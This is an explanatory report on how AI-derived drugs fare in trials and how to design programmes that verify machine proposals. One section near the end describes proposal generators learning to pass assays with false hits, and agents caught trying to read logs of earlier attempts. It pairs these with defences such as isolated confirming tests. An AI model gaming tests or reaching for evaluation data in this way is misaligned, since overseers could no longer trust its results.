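Genetic evidence is a useful comparison because it helps researchers choose drug targets. Some people inherit a gene variant that makes a protein less active. If they get a disease less often than other people do, that is good, though rough, evidence from humans that a drug blocking the protein would help.

In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) matched drug programmes with genetic studies of the diseases they were meant to treat. Programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to approval as programmes without it. The benefit was greatest in Phases II and III, as one would expect if genetic evidence mainly helps companies pick the right target.

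Improving Phase I alone could not raise the chance of approval as much. Even if every drug passed Phase I, the chance would rise only by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9.

The 2.6 figure is a correlation, and it may partly reflect companies putting more money and effort into programmes with genetic support. Most programmes have no such support, and a variant that protects someone from birth doesn't show that a drug will help a person who is already ill. But the finding draws on thousands of programmes, so it is much firmer than anything known about AI in Phase II. Companies can also combine the two approaches by using AI to search genetic data for targets.

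### A new candidate's chance of approval

Suppose a company is about to start Phase I with a new AI-designed drug. Its chance of approval is the product of the rates for each step:

chance of approval = Phase I × Phase II × Phase III × regulator's decision

No AI-specific rates exist for the last two steps, so the calculation below uses BIO's 58% and 91% throughout.

| Assumption | Phase I | Phase II | Chance of approval |
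|---|---|---|---|
| No advantage | 52% | 29% | 8% |
| IQVIA's Phase I rate | 75% | 29% | 11% |
| Jayatunga and colleagues' Phase I rate | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Jayatunga and colleagues' rates for both phases | 88% | 40% | 18% |
| AI only postpones failures to Phase II | 75% | 20% | 8% |

About 11% seems a reasonable estimate of an AI-derived drug's chance of approval if nothing else is known about it. PitchBook expects AI to raise that chance from about 8% to 18%, which matches the fourth row. Its forecast therefore depends on treating four successes out of ten in Phase II as a real improvement. Using the ends of the Phase II interval in the same row gives a range of 8% to 31%.

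Santoro reports a similar projection from BCG, in which the chance of success rises from 5–10% to 9–18%. This projection also assumes that AI-derived drugs will do as well in Phase III as other drugs have.

What the company knows about the target should change the estimate more than its use of AI. If a programme without genetic support has a 7% chance of approval, Minikel and colleagues' factor of 2.6 would give a similar programme with support about 18%. (Multiplying this by the AI advantage as well would be risky, because some AI programmes may do better precisely because they chose targets with good evidence.)

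An improvement in Phase I also saves less money than one might expect. Santoro gives average costs of about $4 million for a Phase I trial, $13 million for Phase II and at least $20 million for Phase III. With one trial per phase, and ignoring all other costs, the spending on trials per approved drug would be:

| Change | Chance of approval | Trial spending per approved drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | $175 million |
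| Phase I rate rises from 52% to 88% | 13% | $154 million |
| Phase II rate rises from 29% to 49% | 13% | $119 million |

Both improvements raise the chance of approval equally, but when more drugs pass Phase I, the company has to pay for more Phase II trials, most of which still fail. Bender and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their survey, using a fuller model that compared equal improvements in speed, cost and success at each stage. According to Shaywitz, better success rates around Phase II made the most difference.

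## What individual AI-derived drug programmes show

As of December 2026, no regulator appears to have approved a drug whose molecule an AI system designed. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, could become the first in March 2027, although people disagree about whether it counts as AI-designed. Rentosertib, a drug for scarred lungs, fits that description better but has much weaker clinical evidence. At least six other well-known programmes have stopped.

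Every drug programme involves a target (usually a protein to block), a molecule that acts on it and a disease to treat. The machine may have proposed only one of these. If it designed a good molecule for a target that people chose, and that target turns out not to matter in the disease, the drug's failure is hardly evidence against the machine.

### Rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) gradually scars the lungs, and patients typically live for two to four years after diagnosis. Insilico Medicine (2026) credits its software with finding both the target and the molecule for its IPF drug, rentosertib. One program, PandaOmics, combined data from scarred tissue with papers and patents to rank possible targets. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) reported in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that the enzyme TNIK ranked first in its class.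 Another program, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to fit TNIK's binding pocket.

People still made important choices. Insilico's researchers filtered for targets that were new enough to patent and that a small molecule could block, according to *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*. Cancer researchers had already studied TNIK for years, so the new claim was that blocking it would treat fibrosis. The law firm Steptoe points out that the drug's two patents name only human inventors, but this is weak evidence about the software's role because US law doesn't allow a machine to be an inventor.

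The first test of the claim in patients was a Phase IIa trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. *AI Meets IPF*, an essay by the trial team, describes it. The trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China and randomly assigned them to one of four groups for 12 weeks. Three groups of 18 took rentosertib, at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day, and the other 17 patients took a placebo. About half of the patients were also taking one of the two standard IPF drugs, nintedanib or pirfenidone.

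The trial's main purpose was to check safety. Side effects were about as common with rentosertib as with the placebo, and serious ones were rare. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium among the rare problems. The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, which normally falls as IPF gets worse:

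| | 60 mg once a day | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 18 | 17 |
| Average change in lung capacity | +98.4 mL | −20.3 mL |
| 95% interval | +10.9 to +185.9 mL | −116.1 to +75.6 mL |

### What a trial of 71 patients can show

Whether the drug worked depends on how the 60 mg group compares with the placebo group. The difference between them is 119 mL, and combining the two groups' intervals gives a range of about −11 to 248 mL, so the result is encouraging but compatible with no effect. The interval for the 60 mg group alone excludes zero, but it leaves out the uncertainty in the placebo group's average, which is just as large.

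The 60 mg group was also the best of three. If all three doses had the same effect, luck alone would make the best group of this size look about 35 mL better than it really was. On the other hand, a real effect might well be strongest at the highest single dose. (The patients who took 30 mg twice a day got the same total amount of the drug but improved less.)

The placebo group had 17 patients, so a single patient could change the result. Insilico Medicine discloses that one of them had two measurements before treatment that differed by more than 600 mL. An error of 600 mL in one patient would move the group's average by 35 mL, which is more than the group's entire published decline of 20 mL. Insilico's first announcement, in November 2024, gave the decline as 62 mL, a figure more favourable to the drug. Leaving out this one patient could account for the difference between the two figures.

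Reports also differ on whether rentosertib adds any benefit to the standard drugs. Saintsing, in *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*, reports that it added none when combined with them. Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist who wasn't involved in the trial, said he would want to understand why before starting a larger one. The trial paper describes a similar trend whether or not patients took a standard drug. If the 60 mg group split evenly between the two, each subgroup had only about nine patients on that dose, too few to settle the question.

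The trial was also too small and short to establish that rentosertib is safe for long-term use. Patients would probably have to take the drug for years, but the trial tested it for only 12 weeks. Even if none of the 54 patients who took it had a particular side effect, the true rate of that side effect over 12 weeks could still be as high as about 7%.

The blood tests offer some support for the idea that the drug reduces scarring. Levels of a protein involved in making scar tissue fell most in the 60 mg group, and patients with larger falls tended to gain more lung capacity. But the analysis covered many proteins, so some correlations could have arisen by chance.

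### The Phase III trial of rentosertib

Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico took rentosertib straight to Phase III in China without a Phase IIb trial. Phase IIb trials are usually larger than Phase IIa trials and help to settle the dose. The first patient in the Phase III trial took the drug on 9 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. Insilico plans to enrol 320 patients and give them either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks.

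The larger trial should give a much clearer answer. If half the patients take the placebo, and lung capacity varies as much between patients as it did in the smaller trial, the margin of error on the difference between drug and placebo will shrink from about 130 mL to about 43 mL. Changes over a year probably vary more than changes over 12 weeks, so the real margin may be wider. A clear success would support both the target and the molecule. A failure would be harder to interpret, because TNIK could be the wrong target or rentosertib could block it too weakly.

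Insilico expects the first results in December 2029 and hopes for approval by September 2030, according to Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*. The software picked TNIK at the end of 2019, so getting from there to approval would take almost 11 years. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that AI greatly speeds up the work before human trials, but that development then moves at the industry's usual pace.

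### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib has far better clinical evidence. The computer contributed the molecule, but the target was not new. Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, an enzyme that relays the immune signals behind psoriasis, and Bristol Myers Squibb had already launched a TYK2 blocker for psoriasis, deucravacitinib, in 2022.

The drug had to block TYK2 without blocking three very similar enzymes, JAK1, JAK2 and JAK3, which was difficult. Blocking those three can cause side effects. On its website Extrapolations, the software company Schrödinger describes how it worked with Nimbus Therapeutics to design a molecule that would bind only TYK2 among the four. One of their methods was free energy perturbation, a simulation that gradually turns one molecule into another and calculates how much more tightly the new one would bind. Takeda, which later bought the drug, reports that in laboratory tests zasocitinib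 was more than a million times as selective for TYK2 as for the other three.

Takeda (2026) gives the results of two large Phase III trials, which compared zasocitinib with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reports a third, which compared it with deucravacitinib. In all three, doctors counted the patients whose skin was completely clear after 16 weeks:

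| Trial | Patients | Zasocitinib | Placebo | Other drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First large trial | 693 | 33.4% | 0.7% | 2.9% (apremilast) |
| Second large trial | 1,108 | 25.2% | 1.1% | 4.3% (apremilast) |
| Head-to-head trial | 606 | 36.5% | – | 13.9% (deucravacitinib) |

In the head-to-head trial, the share of patients with completely clear skin differed by 23 percentage points between the two drugs (confidence interval about 16 to 29), and chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. For every four or five patients given the more effective drug instead of the other, about one more had completely clear skin.

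The head-to-head trial is unusually informative about the computer's contribution because both drugs block the same enzyme in the same disease. The difference in results must therefore come from the molecules or their doses. The trial compared 30 mg of zasocitinib with the usual 6 mg of deucravacitinib, so it can't show whether a higher dose of the older drug would have done as well. But a well-designed molecule should also be safe at an effective dose.

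In the first 16 weeks of the two large trials, 3.0% of patients taking zasocitinib had a serious adverse event, compared with under 1% on placebo and 1.5% on apremilast. Takeda describes the drug as generally well tolerated and reports no new safety signals.

Takeda sponsored these trials, but they were randomised and double-blind. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency are now reviewing the drug. The FDA has granted it priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

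### Whether zasocitinib counts as AI discovery

In an interview with Dermatology Times, Graham Heap, a vice president at Takeda, credited AI with greatly increasing the number of compounds that researchers could design and screen. IntuitionLabs instead traces the drug to physics-based modelling that began around 2016. This modelling calculates binding from the forces between atoms, whereas most of what people now call AI learns patterns from data. Both accounts could be right, because a project can use machine learning to decide which molecules to score and physics to score them.

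Zhavoronkov, who has a rival drug to promote, applies a different standard. He contrasts that drug, rentosertib, which has a new target, with AI-found "me-better molecules for known targets". Zasocitinib would not meet his standard even if AI had designed the whole molecule, because its target was already known.

Zasocitinib is strong evidence that computational design can improve on an existing drug for a known target, but not that a machine can find a new target. It also provides little evidence about language models or other systems that learn from data. It is therefore much more relevant to judging a molecule from a physics-based program than to judging a new target from PandaOmics.

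### Baricitinib and the question of approval

Baricitinib was already a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis when the company BenevolentAI used its software to look for drugs that might help against COVID-19, so the software proposed only a new use for it. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* explains that the system searched the biomedical literature and a network of drugs and their targets. The search found that baricitinib blocks AAK1, an enzyme that may help the virus enter cells. The drug also reduces inflammation.

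Clinical trials then found that baricitinib helped patients hospitalised with COVID-19. The FDA authorised it for emergency use in 2020 and fully approved it for COVID-19 in 2022. The trials confirmed that the drug works, but not that it works by blocking AAK1. Other drugs that reduce inflammation, such as dexamethasone, also prevented deaths from COVID-19, so baricitinib's benefit may have little to do with keeping the virus out of cells, and the machine's proposal may have succeeded for a partly wrong reason.

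Whether an AI-derived drug has reached the market depends on whether matching an old drug to a new disease counts. Dubach wrote in *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* (2026) that no AI-discovered drug had received FDA approval. Khairil, Benny and colleagues refer in *AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) to a limited number of approved "AI-assisted" therapeutics. Both statements can be true if "discovered" means that AI designed the molecule and "assisted" includes finding a new use for an existing drug.

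### Programmes that stopped for lack of benefit

BenevolentAI's software also proposed Trk receptors, a family of proteins that seemed to be involved in both itching and inflammation, as a target for treating eczema. The company tested BEN-2293, a cream that blocks them, in a Phase IIa trial. In April 2023 it announced that the cream had met the main goal of safety but had not reduced itching or inflammation significantly more than a placebo. The proposal as a whole failed, but the result is strong evidence against the target only if enough of the drug got through the skin to block the receptors.

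Recursion's REC-994 was already a known compound when image-analysis software helped to pick it out. The compound had made cells with a genetic defect look healthier. The defect causes cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of fragile blood vessels form in the brain. Recursion ran a Phase II trial in 62 patients and announced in September 2024 that the drug was safe and that brain scans showed a promising trend at the higher dose. Patients had not noticeably improved. In May 2025 the company reported that longer follow-up had not confirmed the trend, and dropped the drug.

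REC-994 is a reason to be cautious about rentosertib. Both drugs met a main goal of safety in a small trial and had an encouraging secondary result at the highest dose. BEN-2293 also met its main goal. A headline that a Phase IIa trial "met its primary endpoint" may therefore mean only that the drug seemed safe, so it is worth checking what the endpoint was.

Verge Genomics used human tissue data to choose the target of VRG50635, a drug for the fatal nerve disease ALS. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, lists it among the field's high-profile setbacks because it didn't get beyond an early-stage trial. Verge apparently stopped work on the drug because it showed no sign of helping patients. Many other ALS drugs have failed too, so this failure is only modest evidence about how well Verge's software chooses targets.

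### Programmes that stopped for safety or other reasons

Schrödinger designed SGR-2921 to block CDC7, an enzyme that cancer cells need to copy their DNA. The company stopped its Phase I trial in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia in August 2025, after two deaths that it considered related to the treatment. It also reported early signs that the drug acted against the cancer. The programme failed on safety, but the deaths alone don't establish whether the problem was this particular molecule or blocking CDC7 in general. Testing a CDC7 blocker with a different structure would help to distinguish the two.

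SGR-2921 and zasocitinib both came from Schrödinger's physics-based design work, so a tally that counts zasocitinib as a success for AI should also count SGR-2921 as a failure.

EXS-21546 is a less clear-cut case. Exscientia designed it to block a receptor that tumours exploit to hold back the immune system. In October 2023 the company ended the early-stage trial because it expected difficulty finding a dose that would be both effective and safe, and it moved its resources to other cancer drugs. The decision was partly scientific and partly commercial, and the company made it before completing a test of whether the drug worked.

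Exscientia also designed DSP-1181, the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, with the Japanese company now called Sumitomo Pharma. It was meant for obsessive-compulsive disorder and acted on a well-known serotonin receptor, so AI again contributed the molecule, not the target. The companies stopped after Phase I because the results did not meet their criteria, which they didn't publish. The drug may have been safe but fallen short on something else, such as how long it stayed in the blood. This outcome doesn't show whether the drug would have helped patients.

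### What counts as a failure

Companies have several reasons for stopping a drug and often give only the most convenient one. Trial registries don't fully solve this problem. "Completed" on ClinicalTrials.gov means the trial ran to its end, whether or not the drug worked. "Terminated" means it stopped early, which can happen because of deaths, slow recruitment or a lack of money.

A good test is whether a richer company with the same data would have continued. It probably would not have continued BEN-2293, but EXS-21546 is less certain because another company might have tried more doses. If a company stops a promising drug because it has run out of money, the outcome provides almost no evidence about the machine's proposal. Investors should still count it as a failure because they lose their money either way.

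Companies in this field have often had money troubles. Khairil and colleagues describe how the market values of BenevolentAI, Exscientia and Recursion fell after early clinical results disappointed investors. Recursion acquired Exscientia in 2024. Recursion was also cutting several other programmes when it dropped REC-994. The weak follow-up data were a good reason to stop, but a company with more money might have taken longer to decide.

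The table separates what the machine proposed from the reason each programme stopped:

| Drug | Disease | What the machine proposed | Furthest trial | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baricitinib | COVID-19 | A new disease for an existing drug | Phase III | Approved |
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | The molecule | Phase III | Under review |
| Rentosertib | IPF | The target and the molecule | Phase III | Trial under way |
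| REC-994 | Cerebral cavernous malformation | A new disease for an existing compound | Phase II | Stopped: early trend didn't last |
| BEN-2293 | Eczema | The target | Phase IIa | Stopped: no significant benefit |
| VRG50635 | ALS | The target | Early trial in patients | Stopped: apparently no benefit |
| SGR-2921 | Leukaemia | The molecule | Phase I | Stopped: two deaths |
| EXS-21546 | Solid tumours | The molecule | Phase I/II | Stopped: safe and effective dose seemed unlikely |
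| DSP-1181 | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | The molecule | Phase I | Stopped: unpublished criteria not met |

### Why these cases give no success rate

Three of the nine programmes in the table are still going or have led to an approval, but that fraction is not a reliable estimate of how often AI-derived drugs succeed, because these are famous cases. Some became famous because they got further than the rest, and others because an expensive company failed publicly. A drug that a small company quietly abandoned after Phase I is unlikely to be among them. There are more than 173 AI-derived drugs to choose from, and a different nine could give almost any success rate.

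Insilico's pipeline shows how strong this selection can be. By July 2026 the company had nominated 31 drug candidates for development, and regulators had cleared 13 of them for human trials. Rentosertib is the only one in Phase III, so judging Insilico's software by rentosertib alone means judging it by its most advanced result. One in 31 is not a success rate either, because many of the other candidates are younger and may still reach Phase III.

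The two stopped drugs with machine-chosen targets seem to have failed because they didn't help patients, while the three with machine-designed molecules were stopped before a proper test of benefit. These five hand-picked cases fit the idea that AI is better at designing molecules than at choosing targets, but they are far too few to support it.

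## How to design a verification programme

A team with more machine proposals than it can properly test should usually run a cheap test on all of them, then an expensive, independent test on those that pass. In the example below, this finds about 13 of the 20 true proposals in a list of 1,000, for roughly a ninth of the cost of running the expensive test on all 1,000. The team can rely on the results only if it takes some precautions, most of which cost little.

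Suppose K7's chemists get 1,000 new molecules from their generator. The table lists the steps in order. The costs are assumed, and one unit is the cost of one first test.

| Step | Error it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim and the standard of success | Choosing a flattering standard after seeing the results | A day or two of planning |
| 2. Register the full list of proposals | Quietly dropping the failures from the denominator | Almost nothing |
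| 3. Choose what to test, partly at random | Assuming that the whole list is as good as the top | Some tests go to weak candidates |
| 4. Blind the testers | Reading results in the way one hopes | Somebody has to code the samples and keep the key |
| 5. Include known positives and decoys | Using the wrong power or false-positive rate | About 120 units |
| 6. Confirm with an orthogonal test | Accepting an artefact of the first test | 20 units for each molecule that passes |
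| 7. Have an outside group repeat it | Mistaking an impurity or a local habit for a discovery | Perhaps 100 units per molecule, and months of waiting |
| 8. Publish every result | Giving later readers an inflated base rate | Writing time, and competitors learn from the failures |

(For a theorem with a formal proof, a proof checker replaces most of these steps, though people still have to check the statement.)

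### Fixing the claim and registering the list

The plan should state each claim precisely enough to test, such as "K7 cuts the enzyme's activity by at least half at 10 micromolar, averaged over three runs" rather than "K7 blocks the enzyme". It should also state which readings the team will throw out and how it will handle borderline results. Without such rules, the team that reported K7 could have chosen between survival rates of 90%, 70% and 40% by changing the standard of confirmation. It could also have retested the failures until some passed. If a test has a 5% false-positive rate, an inactive molecule that gets three tries has a 14% chance of passing at least once.

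Preregistration means recording a dated plan before the results exist. Public registries such as the Open Science Framework host these plans for free. The team can still change the plan, for instance if an enzyme proves unstable, but it should record the change and the reason.

The list of proposals should be registered too, including the machine's ranking. A company that wants to keep its molecules secret can publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing one character of the list would change the code, but in practice nobody can work out the list from the code. When the company later reveals the list, anyone can check that it is the original. The hash doesn't show whether the company generated several lists and registered only the best one, so the plan should also state how many lists there were.

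### Choosing what to test

Sometimes even the first test is too expensive to run on every candidate. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 predicted crystals and can afford to make 100. If it makes the 100 ranked highest and half of them form as predicted, it has learned very little about the other 900, because the ranking was meant to put the best candidates first.

Instead, the laboratory could make the top 80 and another 20 drawn at random from the remaining 920. Suppose 40 of the top 80 form (50%) and one of the random 20 does (5%). The best estimate is then 46 successes among the remaining 920, which makes 86 in the whole list, or about 9%. Applying the 50% to the whole list would have given 500. The estimate of 46 is rough, since one success in 20 is compatible with anything from 8 to 217 crystals among the 920, but even that range rules out a 50% success rate for the whole list.

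Testing another 20 crystals from near the top of the ranking, instead of the 20 random ones, might have produced up to ten successes rather than one. But testing the random crystals shows the laboratory whether the ranking is any good and whether it's worth going further down the list. The test of halicin's low-ranked competitors was useful for the same reason.

The sample has to be drawn at random, because a chemist who picks 20 "typical" crystals will probably pick ones that look easy to make. If the laboratory draws a crystal and then can't make it, the crystal should still count as an attempt.

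Most of the budget should still go to the highest-ranked candidates when the ranking is good. Xu and colleagues describe Eve, a robotic system that screened a library of molecules, confirmed the hits and learned from the results. Its developers used economic modelling to show that choosing molecules with AI outperformed standard screening.

### Blinding, known positives and decoys

A tester who knows that the machine ranked K7 first may repeat a disappointing reading but accept a pleasing one. To prevent this, somebody outside the testing team should give each vial a code and keep the key until all the results are in. The person who analyses the readings should be blind too. The labels should still carry any safety warnings, but not the rank.

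Some of the coded vials should contain known positives, which are molecules known to block the enzyme. Others should contain decoys, which almost certainly don't. If no known positive passes, the enzyme has probably gone bad, and the team has avoided recording 1,000 false failures.

Known positives and decoys also measure the test's accuracy under the team's own conditions. Suppose 16 out of 20 known positives pass, and so do five out of 100 decoys. The power is then about 80% (interval 58% to 92%), and the false-positive rate is about 5% (interval 2% to 11%). The uncertainty in the false-positive rate matters more. If 2% of the 1,000 molecules are real blockers, they make up between 13% and 43% of the molecules that pass, depending on where the false-positive rate lies in its interval. A team that can add more controls should therefore usually add decoys.

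Decoys have to resemble the real proposals in properties such as size and solubility, or they will fail too easily and make the test look better than it is. The second test needs different decoys, such as molecules that glow or form clumps, because most of the molecules that reach it will be inactive ones that wrongly passed the first.

The same idea works outside chemistry. A team can check a data-analysis pipeline by feeding it datasets with shuffled labels, and can check a reviewer, human or machine, by planting errors in papers.

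### A two-stage budget

Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 molecules block the enzyme. The first test costs 1 unit per molecule and passes 80% of active molecules and 5% of inactive ones, so 16 of the 20 active molecules and 49 of the 980 inactive ones pass. The team gives those 65 a second test, which costs 20 units per molecule, is just as accurate and has errors independent of the first test's. About 13 active molecules and two or three inactive ones pass. The first round costs 1,000 units and the second costs 1,300.

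| Plan | Cost in units | True molecules that pass | False molecules that pass | Share of passes that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 1,000 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Second test only | 20,000 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| First test, then the second for those that pass | 2,300 | about 13 | 2 or 3 | 84% |
| Both tests for everything | 21,000 | about 13 | 2 or 3 | 84% |

Giving every molecule only the second test costs almost nine times as much as the two-stage plan. It finds three more true molecules but lets through 49 false ones. This comparison is a little unfair because expensive tests are usually more accurate than cheap ones. But even if the second test had 90% power and a 1% false-positive rate, using it alone would give 18 true molecules and about ten false ones for 20,000 units. The two-stage plan would give about 14 true ones and probably no false ones for about 2,300 units.

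The two-stage figures hold only if the two tests don't share errors.

The two-stage plan loses seven of the 20 true molecules, four of them in the first test. With a more lenient first test that had 95% power and a 15% false-positive rate, the plan would find 15 true molecules instead of 13 and cost about 4,300 units. Each extra true molecule would cost more than 800 units. If the generator can supply another 1,000 molecules of the same quality, testing them would cost only about 180 units per true molecule found. A more lenient first test makes sense when the list is fixed and missing a true proposal would be expensive.

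### Outside repeats and publication

An outside laboratory could retest all 15 surviving molecules for 1,500 units, at 100 units each. The CACHE challenges are a good model. The laboratory should make or buy its own samples, follow a written protocol and be paid the same whatever it finds. It should also receive a few decoys.

If only five results can be repeated, the team should draw them at random or choose those somebody is about to rely on. Choosing the five most impressive would give a repeat rate that applies only to impressive results.

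The last step is to publish the results for all 1,000 molecules, including the ones that failed. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* (Niazi, 2026) requires only that a team document its failures, and allows it to keep them in an internal archive. That helps the team avoid repeating its mistakes, but nobody else can use the archive to calculate a base rate. Niazi also writes that unsuccessful attempts to test AI predictions are markedly underreported, which is a good reason to ask for publication. A company worried about competitors could publish after filing its patents.

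### How many proposals to test

If each proposal has a chance p of holding up, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a team needs to test

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

proposals, rounded up. When p is small, this is close to 3/p.

| Survival rate | Where a rate like this appeared | Proposals to test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Agents' hypotheses that experts picked for a first test in cells | 5 |
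| 27% | Proteins designed by Claude | 10 |
| 9% | New crystals from the large databases | 32 |
| 1% | Molecules for difficult drug targets | 299 |

The estimate of 32 tests is only as accurate as the survival rate used to calculate it. For crystals that rate is 9%, with an interval from 3% to 23%. A laboratory would need to test 12 crystals if the true rate were 23%, but 99 if it were 3%. A cautious laboratory would plan for more than 32, or test in batches and revise the estimate after each one. The formula also assumes that the proposals succeed or fail independently, so it does not apply to 32 variations on one crystal.

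If p is the share of proposals that are true, rather than a measured survival rate, the team should multiply it by the power of the tests. In the two-stage plan, 2% of molecules are real blockers and 64% of those pass both tests, so the adjusted p is 1.28%. A 95% chance of finding at least one real blocker then takes 233 molecules and about 540 units.

By the same equation, a team that finds no errors in n random checks can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were 3/n, the chance of finding no errors would be about 5%.

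OpenAI's October release contained about 397 papers without formal proofs. If mathematicians drew 60 of them at random, read them carefully and found no fatal errors, they could say that fewer than 5% of the papers, or about 20, had one. At a week per paper, this would take one expert more than a year. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 papers. If the readers found one error in the 60, the limit would rise to about 4.7/60, or 8%. If careful readers catch only 80% of errors, finding none in 60 papers is equivalent to 48 perfect checks, and the limit would be about 6%.

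A random audit of rejected candidates works poorly when it would find more false positives than true ones. In the two-stage example, the first test rejected 935 molecules, of which four were true. If the team gave 50 of the rejects the second test, two or three would pass, and nearly all of those would be false. The team would spend 1,000 units and learn almost nothing. Running known positives through the first test is a cheaper way to estimate what it misses, but the estimate applies only to molecules similar to those chemists already know.

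### When the proposer learns to pass the test

The false-positive rate, treated so far as a fixed property of the test, can change when the system that makes the proposals learns from the test's results. A generator rewarded for each molecule that dims the glow may learn to produce blockers, but it may also learn to produce molecules that absorb light. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the reward is the same for both.

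Suppose this raises the first test's false-positive rate from 5% to 30%. Of the 980 false molecules, 294 now pass, and the two-stage plan costs 7,200 units instead of 2,300. If the second test works as before, 47% of the final list is true, down from 84%. If the generator has learned to produce false molecules that pass each test 30% of the time, about 88 of them get through both and only 13% of the list is true.

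The team can watch for this by tracking what share of the molecules that pass the first test also pass the second, which was 23% in the original example. If the generator exploits flaws in only the first test, the share drops to 9%, even though more molecules pass that test. If it exploits flaws in both tests, the share rises, which can be mistaken for progress.

For that reason, at least one test should never feed back into the generator. The team can use the first test's results for training and keep the confirming test separate, with its data and scoring code on a machine that the proposing system can't reach. This matters especially for agents that can open files, like those ARIA caught trying to read the logs of earlier attempts. Limiting the number of submissions also helps, because even a bare "pass" or "fail" reveals some information.

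The other defence is to vary the tests between rounds. The team can change the dye, buy the enzyme from a different supplier and replace the decoys, so that a trick that worked last time may stop working. This makes results from different rounds harder to compare, but the team can include the same few molecules in every round to see how much the test has changed.

These measures give the generator less feedback, so it will improve more slowly. Xu and colleagues point out that in laboratories where software chooses the experiments, a badly run experiment and a badly chosen one can both lower the same reward, so the reward doesn't show which problem to fix. A system tuned on that reward can run more experiments without producing better evidence for any claim.

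### Whether to demand an explanation

Some people would not trust a machine's proposal until somebody can explain why it is true, while others would judge it only by whether it passes the tests.

Medicine has often judged treatments by their results, which is a good argument for judging machine proposals the same way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Insisting on an explanation would have kept an effective drug from many patients. Explanations can also be wrong when the proposal is right, as may have happened with baricitinib. And a language model can write a plausible mechanism for a false claim as easily as for a true one.

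The argument for demanding a mechanism is that a test covers only the conditions in which it was run. If K7 lowers a marker of kidney damage in 200 patients over three months, a doctor can't tell from that result alone what will happen to older patients, or after five years. Somebody who knows how K7 works can make a better guess, and may foresee a side effect too rare to show up in 200 people. Niazi adds that agreement with clinical results may be a coincidence if nobody can trace it back to validated molecular predictions.

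These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a proposed mechanism can itself be tested. If K7 works by sitting in a particular pocket of the enzyme, it should stop working on a mutant enzyme with that pocket blocked. A mechanism is evidence only once it has passed a test like this, and until then a team shouldn't relax any other check because of it.

A tested mechanism matters more the further the intended use goes beyond the tests. Test results alone are probably enough for a battery electrolyte that a company has run for thousands of hours in the same cells it will sell. If patients will take a drug for decades but its trials lasted only a year, it makes sense to want a tested mechanism as well. Still, the lack of one is a weak reason to reject a drug that has clearly helped people in large trials.

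### Matching the check to the harm

The right amount of checking depends on what happens if a false proposal gets through. If acting on a true proposal brings a benefit B and acting on a false one does harm C, acting is worthwhile on average when

probability that the proposal is true > C / (B + C)

Suppose the next step for K7 is more chemistry, which wastes 100 units if K7 isn't real and gains 900 if it is. The threshold for going ahead is a 10% chance that K7 is real. A molecule that has passed only the first test has a 25% chance, so the team can go ahead without the expensive test.

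If acting on a false proposal would do 19 times as much harm as acting on a true one would do good, acting is worthwhile only when the proposal is more than 95% likely to be true. The two-stage plan reaches only 84%, so the team needs another check. A positive result from an outside repeat would raise the probability to about 99%, if the repeat is as accurate as the earlier tests and its errors are independent of theirs. Harm and benefit are often hard to quantify, but even a rough ratio can show whether a proposal needs one test or three.

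### The FDA's guidance on AI models

Regulators use similar reasoning. The main American document, the FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), covers AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The FDA's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the agency's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*.

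The draft recommends seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the "context of use", meaning the model's exact role and what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for establishing that the model's output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for this use.

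Model risk combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants an AI model to decide which trial participants can go home after a dose. The model alone makes the decision and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high. In another, an AI system uses photographs of vials to check that they contain the right amount of an injectable drug. A wrong amount could also be serious, but the manufacturer measures a sample from every batch by other means, which lowers the model's influence, so the risk is medium.

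The sample from each batch is an audit like the ones described above, so its size matters. If the manufacturer measures 30 random vials and finds no errors, it can rule out only error rates above about 10% in that batch.

For a high-risk model, the FDA expects stricter performance criteria and may ask for full details of the model, its data and its training. For a low-risk model, it may ask for very little. It recognises that people may find it hard to understand how a model reached its conclusions. To address this, it asks companies to describe how they developed the model, which is much less demanding than explaining each output.

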